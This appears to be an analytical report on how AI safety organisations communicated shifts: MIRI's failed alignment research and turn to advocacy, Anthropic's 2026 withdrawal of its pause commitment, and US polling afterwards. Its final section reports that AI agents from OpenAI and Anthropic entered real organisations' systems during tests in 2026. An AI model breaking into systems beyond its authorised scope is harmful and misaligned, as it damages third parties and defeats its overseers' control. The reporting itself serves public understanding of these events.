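Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. The post drew 12 comments, and the highest-rated one opened with thoughts on the value of focus. MIRI began its next fundraiser four days after the announcement. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). The secrecy may have put some donors off, but Soares had also written that MIRI was less short of money than before, which gave donors a good reason to give elsewhere.

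After this, MIRI's silence was hard to interpret. When an institute that normally publishes its results goes quiet, something may be wrong, but MIRI now had a policy of secrecy and would be quiet whether its research was going well or badly.

### "Largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff were leaving and others wanted to rescue the project. MIRI had no new plan yet and was just as pessimistic about most other people's approaches to alignment.

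MIRI (2020) also posted a short notice on LessWrong, and subscribers received MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The wording varied a good deal.

| Where | How MIRI described the result |
|---|---|
| LessWrong notice, first sentence | "largely failed" |
| Full update, near the beginning | "limited progress" |
| Full update, further down | "largely failed" |
| Newsletter | "less concrete progress than we expected" |

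Someone who read only the newsletter would have learned that MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for approaches more likely to succeed, but might have taken this for an ordinary disappointment.

In December 2019, MIRI said it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. That may well have been true, but Soares gave up partly because the work was too slow, given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. A donor who took "steady progress" to mean that the work was on track would have been badly surprised a year later.

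Spending and staff numbers didn't help outsiders judge MIRI's progress either. MIRI spent more in 2020 than in any other year from 2019 to 2024, and its team was at its largest, so an outsider judging by size would have thought it was doing better than ever. Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million that year, so MIRI could afford to skip its winter fundraiser and wait until its plans were firmer before appealing to donors. Its next fundraiser was in 2025. Charities explain themselves to small donors mainly when they ask for money, which MIRI did not need to do for five winters.

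### A partly serious April Fool's post

By late 2021 Yudkowsky thought the situation looked "incredibly grim". On 1 April 2022 he announced in the title of a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He argued that humanity would very probably not survive, and that people should try to improve the odds a little without expecting to succeed. Towards the end he half-pretended that the post was an April Fool's joke.

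Readers could not tell whether they had read a joke, one man's opinion or MIRI's policy. A MIRI staff member explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and the passage about April Fool's Day were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, but MIRI had not given up and did not expect its researchers to adopt his outlook. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the risk of AI going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. All five were very worried, but the chance they saw of avoiding this ranged from about one in three to one in fifty.

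One reader replied that if this was MIRI's best explanation, nobody should be surprised that people were confused. The reader had begun to suspect that MIRI had no idea what to do next, and thought some people in every part of the field no longer understood what MIRI was for. The suspicion was reasonable, since MIRI had said in 2020 that it was still searching for a plan. The staff member felt that MIRI had made most of these points in public before, but agreed that a single post setting out its strategy was overdue. MIRI published one in January 2024.

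Later in 2022, a staff member mentioned in another discussion that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. This surprised one commenter, although Soares's statement had been public for over a year. The commenter had thought MIRI was still working out how to make an AI do what people would want if people were wiser and better informed, with research on logic and decision-making as the technical groundwork.

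The staff member replied that MIRI's research had produced something, but too slowly to matter, and that it had never really been about the goal the commenter described. So the commenter's picture of MIRI was partly out of date and partly wrong from the start.

### From research to "shut it down"

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. But after the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected, so an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI now seemed a little less hopeless. MIRI still called such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but pursued them because every other plan it knew of seemed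 even less likely to work. MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023, so even attentive readers learned of it months later.

MIRI published a dissent from one of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, alongside the announcement. She thought MIRI was still best at research, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Many readers admired MIRI's candour. One praised the humility it must have taken for such a prestigious research institute to put research second. Another called the change rational and timely, but wondered whether people MIRI had probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do policy work. Some experiments on people who confess their lapses suggest that admitting failure may have made MIRI seem more honest, but the admission could not show that MIRI would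 do its new work well.

Other readers thought the announcement would do harm. One said that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another reader also found the news demoralising but replied that if the problem can't be solved in time, MIRI should say so.

Another reader questioned whether MIRI could know this, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought filled space, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The reader argued that such work looks strange to most of the world until it suddenly makes sense. If alignment is like this, outsiders may see no progress until shortly before the problem is solved, and people inside the field may be hardly better at predicting the solution.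 However, physics has also produced many strange ideas that never made sense, and MIRI thinks there is a deadline.

A longstanding critic wrote that MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve alignment quickly, and was now probably too confident that nobody could. There was also a practical worry that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being very hard, an apparent breakthrough could destroy its credibility. Even an illusory breakthrough could do this, because most people can't tell real progress from fake.

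MIRI's defenders replied that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. That is a fair answer only if the apparent progress is real. One defender also pointed out that policymakers can check some claims more easily than others. They can establish that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but would find it much harder to establish that a solution is generations away. If so, MIRI would do better to base its public case on the first two claims, which don't depend on its forecast.

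In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, which stated its aim more bluntly. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI had rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic.

Readers again praised the directness, but one attacked Yudkowsky's forecasting record. The critic said Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write an AI that would then improve itself, played down the importance of computing power, and mocked the approach that led to today's systems. MIRI's supporters answered that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, just as someone playing a much stronger chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

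The critic thought this comparison far too vague to show that catastrophe was predictable. People know a chess program will win because they have seen such programs win many times, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's record is therefore a good reason to doubt his confidence. But even if he was wrong about how people would build powerful AI, it could still be hard to align.

Someone also asked how MIRI would judge whether its new strategy was working. Its communications manager replied that the only measure that really mattered was whether humanity survived. She hoped that new staff would soon be producing good material much faster, but preferred not to set public deadlines for MIRI's work because she thought doing so would make MIRI less likely to succeed. She may have been right, but her answer left readers without a timetable for checking MIRI's progress.

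### A quiet year and a bestseller

Near the end of 2024, some readers wondered what MIRI had been doing. A staff member answered that MIRI had looked quieter than in 2023 in large part because it was changing direction. It had been hiring, moving to a larger office and working on projects it was not ready to announce. Its staff page was out of date.

*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former English teacher called Mitch, was franker. "We aren't shipping enough yet," he wrote, and he understood why readers might find MIRI's output disappointing. He put this down partly to the team's very high standards. They tried to avoid weak arguments and exaggeration, and struggled to write engagingly without sounding as if they were selling something. That winter, MIRI had put research second but had not yet published much for the public, so an outsider could not have told whether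 it was preparing something important or drifting.

One of the unannounced projects was presumably Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025. That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. It reported that strangers now seemed more aware of the danger and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, although it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. These were MIRI's own impressions, reported while it was asking for money.

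One commenter, who believed that MIRI kept most of its work secret because the work was too dangerous to publish, asked for a list of what it had produced and spent in recent years. A staff member replied that people made too much of the secrecy policy, which MIRI had adopted years earlier. According to the staff member, MIRI didn't publish full lists mainly because it wanted to try unusual projects without having to justify each one.

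The commenter then asked which projects had succeeded and which had failed. Speaking only for himself, the staff member counted the theoretical research and the book as clear successes. He described an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, but said it had led to essentially nothing. This was much blunter than the 2020 newsletter. The dates are also confusing, because MIRI had already given up on its main project by the end of 2020. He may have meant the last part of that project or a later one.

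Critics can misremember the past too. In the same discussion, one critic claimed that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to come from hand-written rules and symbols rather than from neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Another reader cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky doubted that the usual hand-written systems would ever achieve general intelligence. The critic stood by the claim, but in January 2026, after finding the old messages, added a warning that they had misremembered important details.

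MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and give more help to others warning about superintelligence. It also wanted to turn its draft of an international agreement into specific proposals for politicians. Soares defended the book's argument at Harvard that March. MIRI had begun the year calling for an international halt, a far more radical demand than the outside evaluations OpenAI agreed to in the autumn.

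### Why readers fell behind

Secrecy explains why outsiders could not see the research going badly before December 2020. It can't directly explain why a commenter was still surprised in 2022, because by then MIRI had reported the failure in the first sentence of a public notice. But it may have contributed indirectly. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work, which it warned was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The commenter associated MIRI with logic and decision-making, as anyone might who knew only its published papers. Such a reader would have seen new papers on similar subjects in 2020 and had no reason to think the main project was in trouble.

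MIRI's mixed tone better explains the confusion of April 2022, when people had read Yudkowsky's post but didn't know how to take it. The effect lasted until at least January 2024, when a commenter welcomed MIRI's new strategy as an improvement on its earlier resignation to death, although MIRI had denied almost two years earlier that it had given up. The commenter later apologised, and somebody defending MIRI's honesty conceded that the 2022 post had been needlessly confusing. But tone matters only to people who have read a statement, and the commenter who was surprised in 2022 seems to have missed MIRI's 2020 statement.

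The most likely explanation for the longest delay is therefore that readers checked infrequently. They were not entirely to blame, since more than three years passed between MIRI's strategy statements of 2020 and 2024. Anyone who missed the first could easily have stayed out of date until the second.

All three explanations rest on a handful of forum comments, which can't show how common the delay was. Readers who already knew that the research had failed had no reason to say so. The people who did comment were also interested in MIRI's work, and some could discuss decision theory in detail, so they were probably much better informed about MIRI than the average donor.

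Almost nothing is known about what the general public thought of MIRI. The Existential Risk Observatory measured the effect of an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* in 2023 and told MIRI that the numbers were "pretty good", but the group studies awareness of the risk, not opinions of MIRI. Most members of the public who have heard of MIRI probably know it from that article, the book or an interview. As far as they know, it has always warned about AI, so they would not see its warnings as a change of strategy. They may also not know that its leaders spent years trying to solve the problem themselves. Learning this could make the warning more convincing, because it comes from people who tried, or less convincing, because they failed.

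## A withdrawn promise at a company: Anthropic's pause commitment

MIRI's change of strategy mattered mostly to people who already followed its work. Anthropic made headlines in February 2026 when it withdrew a public promise to pause the development of more powerful AI models if its safety measures fell behind.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ("Scaling" means making AI systems more capable.) Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was little more use to a terrorist than a search engine. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself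 without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each level required stricter precautions. Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the safety procedures for their level.

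It also explained how a pause would work. Anthropic would test for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months, and each time a model's effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold. If a model triggered a test before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing better tests and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the precautions against theft and escape were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and the company's leaders would consider deleting it. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

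When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in these circumstances. It also called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to revise them quickly. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

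### "They would stop building them"

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, summed up the policy. If Anthropic believed its tools were outstripping its ability to control them and make them safe, she said, "they would stop building them".

| | Popular version | What Anthropic wrote in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What would it do? | Stop building AI | Pause training or delay a release, but keep offering its existing models |
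| When? | If it couldn't make its AI safe | If it couldn't follow its own procedures for preventing catastrophes |
| Who would decide? | Not mentioned | Anthropic |
| Could it change the rule? | Not mentioned | Yes, if its board approved |

West's summary is fair, but it leaves out how much control Anthropic kept. Anthropic set the procedures, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to hold the company accountable.

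The small print still gave readers reasons to take the promise seriously. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it also rejected an argument similar to the one it would later use, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too.

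Staff defended the promise strongly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused people who missed them of laziness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees told him that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Hubinger had thought the commitments had a substantial chance of one day forcing a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

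Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Habryka's quotation from Hubinger is a poor example, but agrees that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement.

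Anthropic therefore led outsiders to expect more than it had written, mainly about how long the promise would last. The original policy was nearly as firm as the popular version about whether the company would pause at all. One critic doubted the promise well before the change, and called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the critic did not expect one.

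### Earlier retreats

Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the second version, of October 2024, widened the emergency exception, which had previously required a rogue state. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

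The policy's opening sentence sounded as firm as before. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated this six weeks later. This wording is closer to West's version than anything in bold type in 2023. The promise would have seemed stronger to someone who read only the first paragraph than to someone who also read the exceptions.

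In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the company had not kept a 2023 promise to define level 4 first, including tests for warning signs. Lovely reports in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said the current one contained thresholds for level 4. Lovely answered that these were less detailed than the promised tests.

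Lovely's word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic's main list of versions did not mention the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it, as he acknowledged in an update. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had applied the level 3 protections as a precaution, without deciding that the model had reached level 3, so it may not technically have broken the promise.

Another reader mentioned that Anthropic had also weakened its security requirements about a week earlier, and Lovely replied that he thought this was the more significant retreat. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, wrote that staff had disagreed about whether level 3 security should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. If staff disagreed about the standard, outsiders had little chance of judging whether Anthropic was meeting it.

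### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

| What an AI model could do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for every leading developer |
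|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its level 3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply level 3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat |
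| Do the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and other projects | Protection against the most powerful states and against insiders, including the company's own chief executive |

The gap between the plans and the recommendations grows as the models become more dangerous. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. However, Anthropic did not lower any protection already in use, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

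Two kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company will report whether it meets them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, will estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. These reports need review by independent experts only in narrow circumstances, although Anthropic has begun trials of outside review.

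### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

The company also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. If Anthropic paused on evidence like this, it would struggle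 to persuade anyone else to follow.

One company may be unable to take the precautions for higher levels by itself. According to RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models needed such protection, but American politicians turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

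Karnofsky adds that the old rules created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have halted the business, so staff felt pressure to find that it hadn't. He thinks difficult but achievable goals work better. The old policy did push Anthropic to build better filters against questions about weapons, which was an achievable goal.

### The critics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers who warned that alignment work can create a false sense of security, told Anthropic's staff that people most need to rely on a promise when keeping it is inconvenient. He argued that the company had used the commitment to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary policies when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but thought it was meant to make regulation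 more likely.

Anthropic could also have foreseen competition, since it already had competitors in 2023. Critics think it has done too little since then to change the political conditions it now blames. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. One commenter wanted the company to say loudly and publicly that market incentives were forcing it to abandon things that were good for human survival.

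Dropping the commitment may also have removed a useful warning. A company that paused would show that it took the danger seriously enough to hurt its own business. Williams and Freund doubt that people would react as strongly if a company reported an unacceptable risk but released the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment makes people act. Other companies might also follow Anthropic in dropping commitments but not publish similar reports.

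The new documents depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, since it sets the goals, assesses its progress and decides what to leave out. Mowshowitz also objects to Kaplan's assurance that the company will do as well as its competitors if they are all doing the right thing, because being no worse than the others is little comfort if every company is reckless.

Part of this dispute is about what would happen if one leading company paused. The pause might alarm governments into acting, or competitors might overtake the company. No company has tried this, so neither side can point to a result. Karnofsky himself can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them in advance.

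The sides are closer on the decision itself than they may seem. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise.

### From the headline to the small print

*TIME* broke the news on the day the new policy took effect. The article's opening sentence called the commitment "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy" (reproduced in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* ran a milder headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", which Mowshowitz thinks leaves out a lot but isn't wrong.

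Some news coverage overstated the old promise. According to *TIME*, Anthropic had committed never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In 2023 Anthropic had required particular precautions for models that reached a new danger level, which is less than a guarantee for every model. The gaming website Attack of the Fanboy, in *Anthropic's terrifying backpedal on its core AI safety commitment leaves experts reeling*, cited *TIME* but wrote that the measures had to be "totally adequate". People who first heard of the promise when Anthropic withdrew it may therefore have heard a stronger version than the company had made.

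Williams and Freund of GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, say that their initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment. They became more positive after studying the new reports and goals, whereas someone who read only a headline would probably have kept that first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They still think that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out its plans and how other companies respond.

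Mowshowitz also read the policy closely but was less forgiving. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, which he considers more honest than breaking it silently later. But he argues that even a justified reversal does harm, because people had relied on the commitment and now have reason to trust the company's future promises less. He thinks it will also be harder to reach agreements between AI companies, or between companies and governments.

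The withdrawn pause reminded Mowshowitz of an earlier disappointment. Many people had believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had made major life decisions on that basis, but the company did not correct them. It later released some of the most capable models in the world and said that it had never promised otherwise. To people who remember this, the withdrawn pause looks like part of a pattern, so the news will damage their trust more. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

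One of his readers no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, but was distressed that people were angrier with Anthropic for breaking safety promises than with OpenAI, which, in the reader's opinion, laughed at the whole idea of safety. The experiments on hypocrisy suggest this might happen because people resent being given a false impression, and a company that never claims to be careful doesn't give them one.

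Some employees publicly expressed regret. Sam Bowman said that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment of 2026, "which is sad". Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy, although he considers the new one a substantial improvement. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn. All three chose to speak in public while working there, so their statements don't show what the rest of the staff thought.

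Most of the argument was about Anthropic's honesty, but the company's announcement also contained bad news about progress in AI safety. Anthropic admitted that it often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a danger threshold, and that nobody yet knew how to provide some of the protection it might need. Painter took the change as further evidence that society was unprepared, because methods for assessing and reducing the risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. An outsider judging whether safety work was on track could have learned more from this news than from the withdrawal of the promise.

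### The dispute with the Pentagon

The reversal came during a confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over the company's limits on military use of its models. Enterprise AI World combined the two stories in its headline, *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense*. A reader could easily conclude that the threats had caused the rollback.

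The dispute is unlikely to be the main explanation for the change. Thomas says many staff could see early discussion of a similar policy by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change a month later. But Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only "very recently", so outsiders can't rule out that the dispute affected the timing.

The two stories probably also pushed opinion in opposite directions. Mowshowitz and Lovely both criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments and praised it for standing up to the government. If the withdrawn promise lowered public approval of the company by six points and the dispute raised it by six, a poll would show no change, and someone might wrongly conclude that nobody cared about the promise. Supporters and opponents of President Trump may also have judged the company by whether it was on their side.

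Sales figures and resignations would be just as hard to interpret. A customer might leave because Anthropic withdrew the promise or because the Pentagon's threats made it look like a risky supplier, while others might subscribe to show support. Many would not have cared about either and just wanted the best model for writing software. An employee who resigned that spring could have been unhappy about the withdrawn promise, the Pentagon dispute or something else.

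Many people had no opinion of Anthropic to change, since fewer than half of the voters surveyed the month after the reversal had heard of the company. Presumably even fewer knew it had a policy on pausing.

An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to read a report about the withdrawn promise, a report about the Pentagon dispute, both or neither. Researchers would then ask them how honest Anthropic seems and how likely AI companies are to prevent a catastrophe. Ideally, they would recruit people who hadn't heard either story, perhaps outside the United States.

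### A change of mind and a broken promise

Anthropic changed its mind about whether committing to pause on its own would reduce the danger. It is less clear whether it also broke a promise. Its board approved the change, as the policy required, and the company announced it publicly. OpenAI, by contrast, promised computing power to its Superalignment team, and Kahn's sources said the company was failing to deliver it while the promise still stood.

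Even though Anthropic followed the procedure, people could still feel cheated. A shop's customers would feel the same if it cancelled their gift vouchers, even with a printed term allowing it to do so at any time. Anthropic had also told people to expect mostly incremental changes, with a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. Removing the central commitment was not incremental, and Anthropic did not claim that there was an emergency. "Broken promise" is therefore a fair description for someone who took a job there because of what the company said in 2023, though it means much less to someone who learned of the policy from *TIME*.

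Different wording would probably have softened the reaction. Anthropic could have written, in the same bold type, "We plan to pause if our safeguards fall behind, but we may continue if competitors go ahead without similar safeguards." METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, suggested a similar exception in 2023. A company that used it would have had to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic added an exception for careless competitors in 2024, but put it in a footnote.

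The conditional sentence would also have earned Anthropic less credit. Fewer worried researchers might have joined, and other companies might have copied a weaker policy. If people judge openly flexible companies as harshly as Huppert's participants judged openly flexible individuals, Anthropic may have gained more from a firm promise that it later withdrew than it would have from an accurate one. Other companies could wrongly conclude that they should also make firm promises they may not keep.

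An expiry date might have been a better compromise. Anthropic could have promised to keep the rule until the end of 2025 and then decide publicly whether to renew it. Staff and legislators would have known how long they could rely on it. Or it could have promised to give six months' notice before weakening the rule, so that people had time to object, look for another job or pass a law.

The argument about wording has continued under the new policy. When Thomas said that Anthropic was "committed" to reporting on the risks of its internal models, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz thinks "intending" would be more accurate. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, so something it wrote in February may no longer be there. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and by 8 July the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

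## Opinion before and after the disclosures of 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, many Americans had never heard of the company. The events that followed between July and September 2026 were harder to ignore. AI companies disclosed that their systems had attacked real organisations. The companies also paused some of their own training, and then asked the whole industry to slow down.

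Pollsters questioned Americans about AI both before and after these events, so researchers can compare the results as a rough natural experiment. However, there is no comparison group that missed the news, and Americans were also arguing about jobs, electricity prices and data centres, any of which could have changed their opinion of AI.

### What the public heard

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later said that its own AI agents (systems that can take a series of actions by themselves) had probably carried out the attack during a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations, also during tests.

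OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a second, broader pause after another incident.

Some employees went further than their companies. Early in September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, who had once defended Anthropic's promise to pause, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower development. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

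President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves.

### Is AI moving too fast?

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans from 24 to 28 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In February, five months before the first disclosure, the figure in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) was 63%. The two figures are nearly the same, but answers to other questions differ.

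| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly, or too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly, or too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as unsure. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so on that basis concern may have fallen. Alternatively, people without an opinion may tend to say "about right" when "not sure" isn't an option. We can't tell from the two polls which explanation is right, but neither suggests a large rise in concern.

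Small changes in a question can shift poll results as much as a summer of news. On 9–11 May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. Less than three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents answered "too quickly", so the overall figure was probably about 65%.

Polls on what to do about AI vary even more. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. In the Politico poll that The Blaze describes, taken on 13–15 September 2026, 48% wanted a pause and 31% did not. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

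Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. This explains these figures better than a collapse in support for a pause just as the case for one became more prominent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

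### How many people fear extinction?

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Other polls in 2026 produced very different numbers.

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
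| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The first figure comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the last from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The first and third figures do not show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger without considering it likely. The two most similar questions, one in June about whether extinction was likely and one in October about whether the risk was high, produced 27% and 33%. The small difference could easily come from the wording, or from the fact that only the earlier poll was limited to voters.

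Some headlines gave the more frightening reading of the results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, but the poll's 63% majority included 26% who saw only a moderate risk.

### Was opinion already settled?

Quinnipiac University asked the same question in March and September. In March, its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point fall is not evidence of change.

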